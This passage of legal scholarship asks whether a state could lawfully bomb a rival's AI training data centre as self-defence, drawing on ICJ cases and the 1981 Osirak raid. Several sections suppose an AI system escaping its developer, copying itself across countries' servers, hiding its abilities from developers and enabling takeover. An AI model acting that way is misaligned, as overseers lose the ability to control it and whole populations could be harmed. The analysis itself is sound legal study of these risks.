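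Part of *Oil Platforms* concerned the scale of the American response. After a mine badly damaged an American warship in April 1988 without killing anyone, the United States destroyed two oil platforms in a larger operation that also targeted Iranian naval vessels. The Court found the operation as a whole disproportionate. In *Armed Activities* the Court did not need to decide whether Uganda's use of force was proportionate, but it remarked that seizing towns and airports hundreds of kilometres from Uganda's border did not seem proportionate to a series of border raids.

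The requirements that force be necessary and proportionate are harder to apply when the attack has not happened. A court can count the ships an enemy has damaged, but it can only estimate the harm a first strike prevented. A government that exaggerates the threat will therefore overstate both its need to act and the amount of force it may use.

### The duty to report

Under Article 51, a state must report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, but it does not need the Council's permission. It can report immediately after it has acted, so it need not warn its target. States can disagree about when the Council has done enough to end the right of self-defence. In April 1982 the Council demanded that Argentina withdraw from the Falkland Islands, but Argentina stayed, and Britain maintained that it could still use force to recover them.

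A failure to report does not automatically make the force unlawful. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ treated it as a possible sign that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence, and in *Armed Activities* the court noted that Uganda had not reported. A report is particularly important after a first strike, because there may be no visible attack for other governments to judge. Germany says that a victim's decision to treat a cyber operation as an armed attack must be "comprehensibly reported" to the international community. A government that secretly sabotages a rival and plans to deny it cannot make such a report, so it would struggle to claim self-defence if its role later became public.

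## Can AI training count as an armed attack about to happen?

State A could justify bombing the data centre as self-defence only very rarely, because training an AI model is not an attack on anyone. To rely on Article 51, A would have to say what the attack was, who would carry it out and why it was about to happen. It would then have to show that bombing was necessary and proportionate. A may be unable to name an attacker if it fears that humans will lose control of the AI. If it fears instead that the other state will use the AI to dominate it, A can name that state as the attacker, but the state may never attack.

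### Can there be an attack that nobody intends?

Suppose the company's system escapes and disables A's electricity grid in winter, killing thousands of people. If B's armed forces had done this deliberately, nearly everyone would call it an armed attack. But here neither B nor the company wanted it to happen.

States have generally not treated accidents, even serious ones, as attacks. The Chernobyl explosion in 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe, but no government claimed a right to use force against the Soviet Union. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, which protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not fire back. These episodes are weak evidence, because force would have achieved nothing in either case and a state may choose not to use a right it has.

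Scholars usually say that a state breaches the ban on force only if it intends to use force, but they disagree about what it must intend. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, describes three versions of the requirement. The strictest requires the state to have meant to hit the target it hit. The version he finds most often requires it to have meant to use force against the country it hit. The loosest requires only that it meant to use force against someone, so a missile that strays into a neutral country would count, but one launched by a technical fault would not.

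Buchan rejects all three and argues that a state can breach Article 2(4) without intention or negligence. One of his examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States attributed to an outdated map. China called the bombing unlawful whether or not it was deliberate but, as Buchan admits, did not expressly mention the ban on force, which weakens the example. His more recent evidence is stronger. In their statements on cyber operations, Australia and New Zealand consider the effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected", so intention is not essential.

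Buchan would still not hold a state responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen. A state has not used force if its surveillance drone crashes into a foreign village in a freak storm, but it has if the storm was forecast and it ignored the forecast. He applies the same test to an AI system that develops an unintended ability to attack. A state that deploys such a system without reasonable confidence about how it will behave should be responsible for any force that results.

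This argument could help State A. If A gave B test results showing that the model could break into power grids, B could hardly say later that the harm was unforeseeable. But Buchan writes about systems that states deploy in or against other countries, and B has deployed nothing. He also writes about the ban on force, and a breach of that ban is not always an armed attack.

Katie Johnston takes the argument further in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), which also contains Buchan's article. She argues that the definition of an armed attack has no mental element, so it makes no difference whether a human or an AI system started the attack, or whether either was mistaken. There is a good practical reason for this view, since a country with missiles flying towards it cannot stop to ask whether someone launched them by accident. That reason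 does not apply to a training run, because A has time to ask. Even after an escape, whether it was accidental would affect whether A needed to use force. If B was already shutting the system down, bombing B would be unnecessary.

### Must the attack be aimed at the victim?

The International Court of Justice came closest to answering this question in *Oil Platforms*. The United States relied mainly on a missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, in October 1987. The ICJ (2003) found that the United States had not proved Iran fired it. The Court added in paragraph 64 that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular ship. It also said there was no proof that the mine that damaged another tanker, the *Bridgeton*, was laid with "the specific intention of harming" American vessels.

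If an armed attack must be aimed at the state that claims self-defence, A's argument fails for the loss-of-control danger. An escaped system might harm A, but only as one country among many. But the requirement is hard to defend as a general rule. Under it, a government could scatter mines across a busy strait and sink ships from ten countries without committing an armed attack against any of them. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, objected to this part of the judgment in 2004.

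The Court was more flexible later in the judgment. In paragraph 72 it accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to trigger the right of self-defence, and it did not repeat the phrase about specific intention. It rejected the American claim about the USS *Samuel B. Roberts* partly because the evidence against Iran was inconclusive, even though other mines in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones.

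A tribunal could reconcile these passages by treating aim as one sign of an attack, and a less important one when a state knowingly uses a weapon that is bound to hit someone. That reading would cover the mines in the strait but not the company in B, which has used no weapon and does not expect to hurt anybody.

### Who would the attacker be?

The training run is the company's act, not B's, and even a subsidy from B would not change that. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did, although it had financed, trained and armed them. A would need to show that B's government directed or controlled the conduct that caused the harm. That might be possible if B's defence ministry had commissioned the model and was supervising the work.

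B could also become responsible for an accident afterwards. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ treated the occupation as Iran's own act once Iran's leaders had endorsed it. Suppose a system escaped and began damaging A, and B decided to keep it running because the damage suited B. A could similarly argue that the damage had become B's own act, which would make it much closer to a deliberate attack.

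If B is not the attacker, A might say that the company is. Some lawyers and governments accept self-defence against private groups, but they were thinking of organisations such as al-Qaeda, which plan to kill people. A company that hopes to sell a product is very different, even if it is reckless.

The remaining possible attacker is the AI system itself. It might resemble an armed group in that it could pursue a goal persistently and resist attempts to stop it. A could argue that its citizens need the same protection from an AI system as from a militia. But courts have not settled whether a private group can commit an armed attack, and A would be asking them to extend a disputed rule to something that is not a person or an organisation. The argument would be most persuasive if the system was already causing deaths in A and nobody else could stop it.

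### Is B "unwilling or unable"?

Some states claim a right to fight an armed group on another country's territory if that country is unwilling or unable to deal with the group. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* traces this doctrine through several operations. In 1996, Turkey defended its incursions into northern Iraq by saying that Iraq could not control the area. In 2011, the United States raided Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan without Pakistan's consent. Many states and scholars still reject the doctrine.

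B's unwillingness to stop the company is not enough for State A to rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. The doctrine concerns only where a victim may fight someone who has attacked it or is about to, and does not turn a dangerous activity into an attack. A government that refuses to halt a training run may simply disagree about the risk, whereas one that shelters an armed group knows that the group exists to use violence.

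The "unwilling or unable" doctrine becomes more relevant once an AI system has escaped and is damaging A from computers in B. A could call B unwilling if it refused to switch those computers off, or unable if it had lost access to them.

A's argument becomes more awkward if the system has copied itself to servers in dozens of countries, because A could then claim the right to bomb a server in any country whose government lacked the skill to remove the copy. Terranova foresees a similar problem with armed groups that use AI weapons. The poorest countries are the least able to fight such groups, so they would lose the protection of their sovereignty most often. She proposes dropping the word "unable", so that a state could use force only where the local government was unwilling to act.

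That change would be hard on a victim state whose people were still dying while the other state's government did its best but could not stop the harm. If the cause were a rogue AI system, however, the victim could often offer engineers and software to that government, which would have every reason to accept them.

### Is a decisive advantage different from a weapon?

If A fears that B will use its AI to dominate other countries, A can easily name the attacker. But B has accepted no limit on AI training, and it would object that it has only acquired a new capability. When the United States complained in *Nicaragua* about the size of Nicaragua's army, the ICJ replied in paragraph 269 that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one, and that this principle applies to all states without exception.

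A would reply that a superintelligence is unlike other weapons. A country whose rival builds better bombers can improve its air defences or build bombers of its own. But it may never catch up with a rival that has a superintelligence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* traces the sabotage forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy* to the same fear of falling permanently behind.

The fear may be reasonable, but states had a similar fear about nuclear weapons, the most destructive ever built, and still did not accept that acquiring them was an attack. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but this did not entitle the Soviet Union to bomb the laboratory at Los Alamos. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet nuclear test, the US Navy secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration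 disavowed the speech.

B might also dominate A without attacking it. Suppose B's AI designs better drugs, cheaper batteries and faster chips than anyone else can make, and A's industries collapse. A would be poorer and weaker, and its government might have to accept B's terms on many things, but none of this would be an armed attack, however decisive B's advantage was.

A would have a stronger case if it had proof that B had decided to use the finished model for an attack. The best evidence would be an order such as one from B's leaders to disable A's air defences as soon as the model was ready and then invade. The training run would then be the last stage in preparing a weapon for an attack that B had already decided on.

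Speeches about winning the AI race would not be nearly enough to show that an armed attack was about to happen. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States pointed out that Iran's president, Ali Khamenei, had indicated three months before the missile strike that Iran would attack the United States if it did not leave the region. The ICJ held that this did not prove that Iran was behind a later attack. A court would presumably be at least as cautious about using hostile remarks to predict an attack that had not happened.

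### Is the attack imminent?

The table shows whether A's evidence at each stage would meet each of the three main tests of imminence. This assumes that A has overcome the earlier objections, so that the harm it fears would count as an armed attack.

| | A has only forecasts | Tests show that the model is dangerous | A system is outside its developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Caroline* formula (an instant and overwhelming need, with no other choice) | Not met | Almost certainly not met, because A still has time to try other measures | Possibly met, if grave harm is close and B is not stopping it |
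| Bethlehem's factors (timing, probability, earlier attacks, scale and later chances to act) | Only the scale of the harm clearly favours A | Scale favours A, and so may the lack of a later chance; there have been no earlier attacks | Most factors favour A, if the system has already begun to cause harm |
| Last-window test (capability, intent and a last chance to act) | Not met | Possibly met for domination, if B has decided to attack; not met for loss of control | Hard to apply, because neither B nor the company intends an attack |

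The choice of legal test matters most at the second stage. Daniel Bethlehem wrote in 2012 that the idea of imminence would "develop to meet new circumstances and new threats", and A would certainly quote him. A could argue that the harm would be enormous and that A would have no later chance to act. But A has no earlier attacks to point to, and a test result that shows only what the model can do is weak evidence of how probable the harm is.

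Michael Schmitt's last-window test requires intent. If A fears a loss of control, it would have to replace that requirement with another, such as strong evidence that the system would cause grave harm whatever its makers wanted. That would be a new rule, without the condition that most clearly separates the test from preventive self-defence.

The "last window of opportunity" test may not be law in any case. In June 2025, after the Israeli and American strikes on Iran, Schmitt and Nicholas Tsagourias argued that it was law, while Marko Milanovic and Adil Haque disagreed. Kevin Jon Heller sided with Milanovic and Haque in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025).

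Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, gives a much stricter test. He writes that, if the law allows anticipatory self-defence at all, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. A nearly finished model would not meet that test, because B could still stop the run or keep the model contained.

At the third stage, A may no longer need to show that an attack is imminent, because the harm has begun. The difficult questions then are whether the harm is an armed attack and whether bombing would end it. If the system has spread to other computers, the last window for acting may have closed before A had enough evidence to justify a strike.

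### The case for not waiting

A's best argument starts from the purpose of self-defence, which the law allows because no country can be expected to accept its own destruction. The tests of imminence assume that a victim will see signs of an attack beforehand, such as troops at the border or missiles on a launch pad. A superintelligence might give no such sign. It could hide its abilities from its developers, and A might notice nothing until its own communications had failed and its armed forces could no longer respond.

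The harm might also be impossible to undo. A country that suffers an ordinary invasion can fight back, find allies and perhaps recover its territory, but after a successful takeover by an AI system, or by a government that controlled one, there might be nobody able to resist. If A must wait until the attack is close in time, its right to defend itself may be worthless. MIRI's draft *Article XII* makes a short version of this argument when it cites the "scale and speed" of the threat.

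Another way to make the argument comes from *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, in which Grimal and Pollard propose that states could rely on advanced AI to predict attacks. If the AI calculated in 2021 that an attack would come in 2029, and that acting early would cause less harm, it would apply the test of necessity to the situation in 2029, and the state could act years ahead. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that the law does not generally allow this at present. Their proposal also needs far better predictions than A has, because experts who disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all cannot calculate what it will do in eight years.

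The argument for acting early is strong, because it would be absurd to require a country to wait until its destruction was certain. But A would have to show that the same reasoning would not also justify many uses of force that should be unlawful.

### The same argument in B's hands

Suppose A's companies are also training advanced models. B could then make the same argument against A with equal force, saying that A might lose control of its models or use them to dominate B, that the harm would be irreversible and that B would get no warning. If A is slightly ahead, B's last chance to act may even come before A's.

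Both states would then simultaneously claim a right to bomb the other. The law of self-defence cannot allow this, because a state has no right to use force against lawful self-defence. If both raids were lawful, neither state would have the right to resist the other's by force. Each side would also have a reason to strike first, and preparations for a defensive strike would look like preparations for an attack.

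The same reasoning would apply beyond AI. In 1983 President Reagan announced research into a shield against nuclear missiles, which Soviet leaders feared would leave them unable to retaliate. A's argument would have allowed them to bomb American laboratories before the shield worked. Governments could make the same argument about research on dangerous viruses or on computers that might break military codes. Programmes would be easier to destroy in their early stages, so states would have more reason to strike when the evidence of a threat was weakest.

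State A could try to limit its claim to dangers that threaten a whole population and are supported by strong evidence that independent experts have checked. That would exclude some of these cases, including State B's claim if A's own laboratories were open to inspection. This narrower test sensibly describes when states should be willing to act together. But if one state could rely on it to act alone, a frightened government would still be deciding whether its own evidence was good enough.

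This matters because a state that attacks by mistake may be legally responsible. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter jet. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a genuine mistake, and several governments seemed to agree. Iran insisted that the shooting would have been unlawful even if the crew had misidentified the aircraft. Milanovic has tentatively accepted a narrow excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot defensive reactions, but this would not cover a raid that A had planned for weeks. Buchan's argument would also count against A, because if states are responsible for force even without fault, there is little room to excuse a sincere error.

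### Does it help that A's survival is at stake?

In July 1996 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on whether states may ever use nuclear weapons. It found that their use would generally violate humanitarian law, but said it could not reach a definite conclusion about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui used his casting vote to adopt it.

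A government that feared extinction would rely on this passage. State A might argue that if the Court would not rule out using nuclear weapons to save a state, it could hardly forbid dropping conventional bombs on one building.

But the Court was discussing which weapon a state might use once it already had a right of self-defence. It did not say that a threat to survival creates that right. In the same opinion, the judges unanimously held that any use of nuclear weapons which failed to meet all the requirements of Article 51 would be unlawful. A would therefore still have to prove an armed attack, or at least an imminent one.

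In the passage, the Court also admitted that it could not decide, which is different from giving permission. Bedjaoui wrote separately that nobody should read it as leaving open the possibility that nuclear weapons are lawful. B could also rely on the passage, perhaps more convincingly than A, because if A began bombing B's data centres, power stations and military networks, B might be the state whose survival was in danger.

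The opinion is more useful to A on how much force it may use. Roscini thinks the Court judged how much force is allowed by what is needed to stop an attack, so a state facing destruction may sometimes use a great deal of force. This helps A only after it has established that it may use force at all.

### Would one strike be enough?

A strike is necessary for self-defence only if it stops the attack. The company could resume training from a saved copy after a strike, as it could after a shutdown, so A would need a plan for using the delay, such as protecting its power grid. Without such a plan, the strike would kill people and gain A very little.

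The alternative is for A to keep bombing. It would have to find the backup copies and destroy the other data centres that could run the model. It might then attack the power stations that supplied them and the factories that made the chips, which would turn a raid on one building into a war against much of B's economy.

A could not justify each raid separately as a small use of force, because in *Oil Platforms* the ICJ judged the April 1988 attacks as part of the whole American operation. Roscini adds that force may continue only until the defending state has neutralised the attack. If A fears superintelligence in general, it is hard to identify when that has happened. B could start training again as long as it had engineers and chips, so A would be claiming a right to bomb B indefinitely.

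A must also choose a lawful target. In the same case, the Court was not convinced by the evidence of military activity on the platforms and said that the nature of the target affects whether force is necessary and proportionate. A commercial data centre is even less obviously military than the platforms were. It might become a military target if B's armed forces were using it, which is more likely in the domination scenario. If the company was doing research that might go badly wrong, the building would probably remain a civilian object.

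Roscini explains why this could make A's strike unlawful even if its claim of self-defence succeeded. The law of self-defence might in rare cases allow a state to hit a civilian object if that was essential to stop an attack, but humanitarian law does not. Humanitarian law also protects the engineers inside, who are civilians, and the hospitals and other customers that rely on the same computers. A could warn the staff to leave, as American forces warned the crews of the Iranian platforms, but the company could then move its model.

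The worst outcome would be a war between nuclear powers. B might think the raid was the start of a wider attack. If A's raid was unlawful, it would itself be an armed attack, and B would have the right to defend itself.

Lawyers have not settled whether A must count B's likely retaliation when it judges proportionality. A good argument against counting it is that an aggressor could otherwise take away its victim's right of self-defence by threatening to escalate. In the 1996 opinion, however, the ICJ said that states considering a nuclear response should bear in mind the profound risks of such weapons. The argument is also much weaker when B has not attacked anyone, because B's people and those of neutral countries would then bear the risk that A had misjudged the AI.

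A temporary cyber shutdown would be less likely to start such a war, although B might misread that too. If the shutdown would delay the run about as long as bombing would, A could not show that bombing was necessary, even if it had proved everything else.

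## Why did the Security Council condemn the Osirak strike?

The closest precedent for bombing a data centre is Israel's air raid on Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Israel said it had acted in self-defence to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted to condemn the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, but they gave different reasons. Some thought a state may never use force before an armed attack, others thought no Iraqi attack was close, and the United States thought Israel still had peaceful options.

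### The reactor and the raid

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, writes that Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight nuclear warheads a year. France refused, and in 1975 agreed to supply a research reactor that was much less suited to making plutonium. But it ran on uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which is also suitable for weapons. France delivered about 12 kilograms of this uranium in June 1980.

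Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had promised not to make nuclear weapons and had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. Inspectors visited the site at Tuwaitha in January 1981 and accounted for all the nuclear material there. Israel had not joined the treaty, and many governments believed it already had nuclear weapons.

Israel tried sabotage before it bombed Osirak. According to Reiter, Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse in April 1979 that damaged the cores of the Iraqi reactors. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq, but the project continued.

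On Sunday 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, shortly before it was due to start operating. Israel lost no aircraft. The raid killed a French technician and, by most later accounts, ten Iraqis.

### Israel's case

At the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981) on 12 June, Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, called the raid an act of "self-preservation" and said Article 51 of the Charter allowed it. He argued that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, that its leaders had spoken of destroying Israel and of acquiring an Arab atomic bomb, and that a country with so much oil had no good reason to insist on weapons-grade fuel. He predicted Iraq would be able to make nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s. He did not say that Iraq was about to attack, or plead necessity as a separate excuse.

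Blum also said that Israel struck when it did because it expected the reactor to start up within weeks, by early September at the latest. Bombing it after that, he said, would have covered Baghdad in radioactive fallout and seriously harmed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Israel had left two smaller Iraqi reactors alone because they were already running. It chose a Sunday evening because it believed the foreign experts would have gone home.

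Blum's deadline was when bombing the reactor would become more dangerous for people in Baghdad. That was a humane reason to strike in June instead of October, but it did not show that Israel had a right to strike at all. An Iraqi nuclear attack, if one ever came, was still years away. Even the last-window test, which lets a state act well before an attack, requires that the enemy has decided to carry one out.

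For legal support, Blum quoted Humphrey Waldock, then President of the International Court of Justice, who had written in 1952 that it would be a travesty of the Charter's purposes to make a state wait for "the first and perhaps fatal blow". At the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) on 19 June, an Iraqi delegate read out the parts that Blum had omitted. Waldock had said that a threatened state must first turn to the United Nations. It could act alone only if the UN's response was obstructed, delayed or inadequate and an attack had become "manifestly imminent" under the strict *Caroline* doctrine. Blum had already told the Council that it was absurd to apply a formula from before Hiroshima to a nuclear threat, but Waldock had applied that formula seven years after Hiroshima.

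### Why did other governments reject it?

The debate lasted nine meetings and included more than fifty speakers. At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981) on 15 June, Spain said that Article 51 limits self-defence to armed attack and gives no right to preventive action. Mexico likewise said that no state could claim self-defence where no armed attack had taken place.

Uganda's ambassador said he could not recall the Council ever accepting a claim of self-defence without a prior armed attack. He added that Israel could not meet the *Caroline* formula, because its own leaders had described months of planning and rehearsal. This second argument would rule out almost any anticipatory strike, since nearly all military operations take planning.

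Britain's ambassador, Sir Anthony Parsons, said that Israel was not responding to an armed attack and that there was "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence". The second point suggests that Britain thought force could sometimes be justified before an attack, since otherwise the first point would have been enough. He also said that Britain did not believe Iraq could make the material for a nuclear weapon.

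Sierra Leone's ambassador, Abdul Koroma, who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, also did not rule out force against an imminent attack. At the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981), he said that a claim of self-defence fails where an attack has neither happened nor become imminent. He pointed out that Israel itself had argued this before the Council in 1951.

Ireland's ambassador, Noel Dorr, gave the most careful response. He said Israel's claim depended on two predictions, that Iraq would secretly build a bomb within three to five years and that it would then use it against Israel. He thought the second was improbable, because such a bomb would also kill Arabs in the West Bank, Jordan and Lebanon. Even if both were right, he said, Israel was claiming a "virtually unlimited" right to defend itself against future dangers that it assessed for itself. By the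 same logic, Iraq could bomb Israel, which many people thought already had nuclear weapons. Dorr also recalled at least three occasions since 1945 when a state must have been tempted to strike a rival about to acquire such weapons but held back.

The United States gave the narrowest reason for condemning the strike. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said Israel had violated the UN Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. She also quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel might sincerely have believed the raid was defensive. Japan similarly thought Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA.

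Blum told the Council on 12 June that Israel had spent years urging European suppliers to stop helping Iraq. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid's lessons, describes diplomatic pressure that continued while the air force planned the raid. But France elected François Mitterrand president in May 1981, weeks before the raid. Reiter describes him as friendlier to Israel and more committed to controlling nuclear exports than his predecessors. Israel's diplomatic prospects had therefore probably just improved, which supports the American objection.

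The table compares what these positions would mean for a state that faces an attack which really is imminent.

| Reason for condemning the raid | Who gave it | Could a state act against an imminent attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had not attacked Israel | Spain, Mexico, Uganda | No |
| No Iraqi attack was imminent | Britain, Sierra Leone | Apparently yes |
| Israel's claim went far beyond an imminent attack | Ireland | Left open |
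| Israel had not exhausted peaceful means | United States | Apparently yes, if peaceful means had failed |

### Could inspectors have caught Iraq?

Much of the debate was about facts. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that Iraq could have misused the reactor in two ways. It could have removed the enriched fuel to make a bomb, but inspectors counted and identified the fuel elements. Or it could have surrounded the core with natural uranium to produce plutonium, but anyone looking at the reactor would have seen the extra material.

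Eklund also corrected a mistake in Israel's intelligence. Israel had said that its bombs destroyed a secret laboratory 40 metres below the reactor, and later changed the depth to four metres. Eklund said that inspectors already knew about this space. It held machinery for the control rods, and its thick concrete and steel ceiling meant that Iraq could not have used it to make plutonium.

Blum replied that inspectors came only a few times a year, announced their visits in advance and saw only what Iraq declared. Iraq had also kept them out for a time in November 1980, after its war with Iran began. These criticisms were fair, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme from them. But much of that programme came after the raid, so its discovery does not show that Iraq could have secretly misused Osirak, where French technicians worked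 alongside the Iraqis.

### What does Resolution 487 say?

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) begins by noting that Iraq had accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities, that the IAEA was satisfied with those inspections, and that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also quotes Article 2(4) of the Charter.

In paragraph 1 of the resolution, the Council "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and of the norms of international conduct. Uganda and many others wanted the resolution to call the raid an aggression, but it does not, and it does not mention self-defence or Article 51. The Council thus rejected Israel's defence without explaining why.

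In paragraph 2, the Council called on Israel not to repeat such attacks or threaten them. This was a practical concern, because Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, had said that Israel would do all it could to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it.

The Council said in paragraph 3 that the raid seriously threatened the whole system of IAEA inspections. A state accepts inspectors partly so that its neighbours will not fear its nuclear programme, and it has less reason to accept them if a neighbour may bomb it anyway. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had told parliament that Iraq had signed the treaty and passed its inspection, "but neither of these facts protected her".

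In paragraph 4, the Council recognised the sovereign right of Iraq and all other states to set up "programmes of technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes. In paragraph 5, it called on Israel to urgently place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The Council did not accept that a state could enforce the inspection system against a participating state while keeping its own facilities out of it.

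In paragraph 6 of the resolution, the Council said that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress" for the destruction, but it set no sum or procedure, and Israel never paid. Kirkpatrick said after the vote that any redress had to take account of the full legal relationship between states in the region. In the resolution's last paragraph, the Council only asked the Secretary-General to keep it informed.

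The resolution imposes no sanctions. Iraq, the Soviet Union and many others had asked for them under Chapter VII of the Charter, and Iraq's foreign minister blamed the American veto for their absence. Ireland firmly condemned the raid but doubted that sanctions would be wise. Blum said Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves". The United States had delayed the delivery of four F-16s, but the Soviet ambassador pointed out that Israel had already received 53.

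The General Assembly went further in resolution 36/27 of 13 November 1981. It called the raid an act of aggression, demanded compensation and asked states to stop supplying Israel with arms. The resolution passed by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions. Israel and the United States voted against it. Such resolutions do not bind states. The American vote suggests that the Council's unanimity in June had depended heavily on leaving out sanctions and the word "aggression".

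### What does the precedent establish?

Resolution 487 is strong evidence that a state may not bomb a foreign facility because it could contribute to a weapon several years later. Even the United States, Israel's closest ally, voted for it. The resolution is much weaker evidence on whether a state may act against an imminent attack, because Council members disagreed about that and did not need to settle it. Uganda said the resolution rejected Israel's whole doctrine of self-defence, but the text never mentions the doctrine.

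State A could therefore argue that its case was more urgent than Israel's. It would have to persuade governments such as Britain that an attack was imminent, and governments such as the United States that it had tried everything short of force. It could not expect to persuade governments that allow self-defence only after an actual attack.

Some lawyers have defended the raid. Anthony D'Amato, an American professor of international law, argued in 1983 and 1996 that it did not breach Article 2(4), because Israel took no territory, left Iraq's government in place and served the wider interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. This argument is hard to reconcile with Resolution 487, in which the Council quoted Article 2(4) in full and then found a clear violation of the Charter.

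Yoram Dinstein does not accept a right to strike before an armed attack begins, but he justified the raid by arguing that Israel and Iraq were still at war. If they were, Israel needed no new right to use force in 1981. Mexico and Uganda had rejected similar reasoning in the debate, denying that a supposed state of war could excuse a new bombing. Uganda cited the General Assembly's definition of aggression, which covers bombardment whether or not anyone has declared war. State A could not use Dinstein's argument in any case, because it is at peace with State B.

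The raid became more popular after the 1991 Gulf War. Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, thanked the pilots for making the American campaign easier. The policy analyst Kenneth Pollack argued that the raid had delayed Iraq just long enough to keep it from ever getting a bomb. Even if he was right, the raid could still have been unlawful, though its success bears on whether the force was necessary.

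### Did the raid stop Iraq's weapons programme?

Reiter doubts that the strike delayed Iraq much. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced in a year ranged from about 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 2 (the Iraqis), 4 (the French) and 8 (the Israelis). Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely have needed between ten and thirty years to make enough for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

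Evading inspection would also have been very difficult. According to Reiter, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to get enough plutonium for one bomb. The French technicians would probably have noticed, and France could have stopped supplying fuel. By December 1981 France had decided to send only less enriched fuel, which could not be used directly in a bomb. It might have done so even without the raid.

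Using Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later, although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, said in a 2003 television interview that the programme had about 400 scientists and technicians and had cost $400 million before the raid, and that it then grew to 7,000 people and $10 billion. These figures may be unreliable, because Reiter shows that Hamza's public statements about other parts of the programme were inconsistent.

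The two scholars disagree about what weapons programme Iraq had before 1981. Reiter writes that Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a nuclear weapon in defiance of the treaty. Braut-Hegghammer sees no real weapons programme at that point. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her view that the nuclear programme was "basically drifting". Both could be right if Hussein wanted a bomb but had not yet organised the work to build one.

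Others argue that the raid gained crucial time. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as much as fifteen years. That estimate seems too high given how close Iraq was to a bomb by 1991, but the raid's defenders have a good point that without it, Iraq might have had both a working reactor and, later, a secret programme. Nobody can be sure what Hussein would have done, but the evidence suggests that the raid strengthened his wish for a bomb and moved the work out of the inspectors' sight. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that other strikes could have the same effect.

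### How does AI training compare?

State A's case for bombing the data centre would be stronger than Israel's in some ways and weaker in others.

| | Osirak | AI training in State B | Effect on the attacker's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a window closing? | Yes, but any bomb was years away | Yes, and the finished model might be usable at once | Stronger |
| Is it dual-use? | Yes, but making plutonium needed extra, visible steps | Yes, and one training run can produce both useful and dangerous abilities | Mixed |
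| Are there inspections? | Yes, by the IAEA, and French technicians were on site | None, unless B allows them | Stronger, unless B offers access |
| Is a treaty in force? | Yes, Iraq had promised not to make nuclear weapons | No | Mostly weaker |
| How reliable is the intelligence? | Experts could estimate plutonium output, and Iraq was openly hostile | Experts cannot reliably predict what a model will do, and B may not be hostile | Weaker |
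| How easy is it to rebuild? | Difficult without a foreign supplier | Fairly easy, from saved copies and in other data centres | Weaker |

A's best argument is that it would have less time to act than Israel had. After the reactor started up, Iraq would still have had to produce plutonium, extract it and build a bomb, and Israel or the inspectors might have had other chances to stop it. A company could copy a finished AI model within hours and use it the same day. Israel could also have bombed the reactor later, though with terrible harm to Baghdad, whereas bombing the data centre after the company had copied the model might achieve nothing.

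Israel argued that it had to strike early because bombing the reactor later could have spread radiation over Baghdad, but this argument does not apply to AI. Bombing a data centre releases no radiation, so A could wait for better evidence during the training run without endangering a city. This makes it harder to excuse a strike at the first stage, when A has only forecasts.

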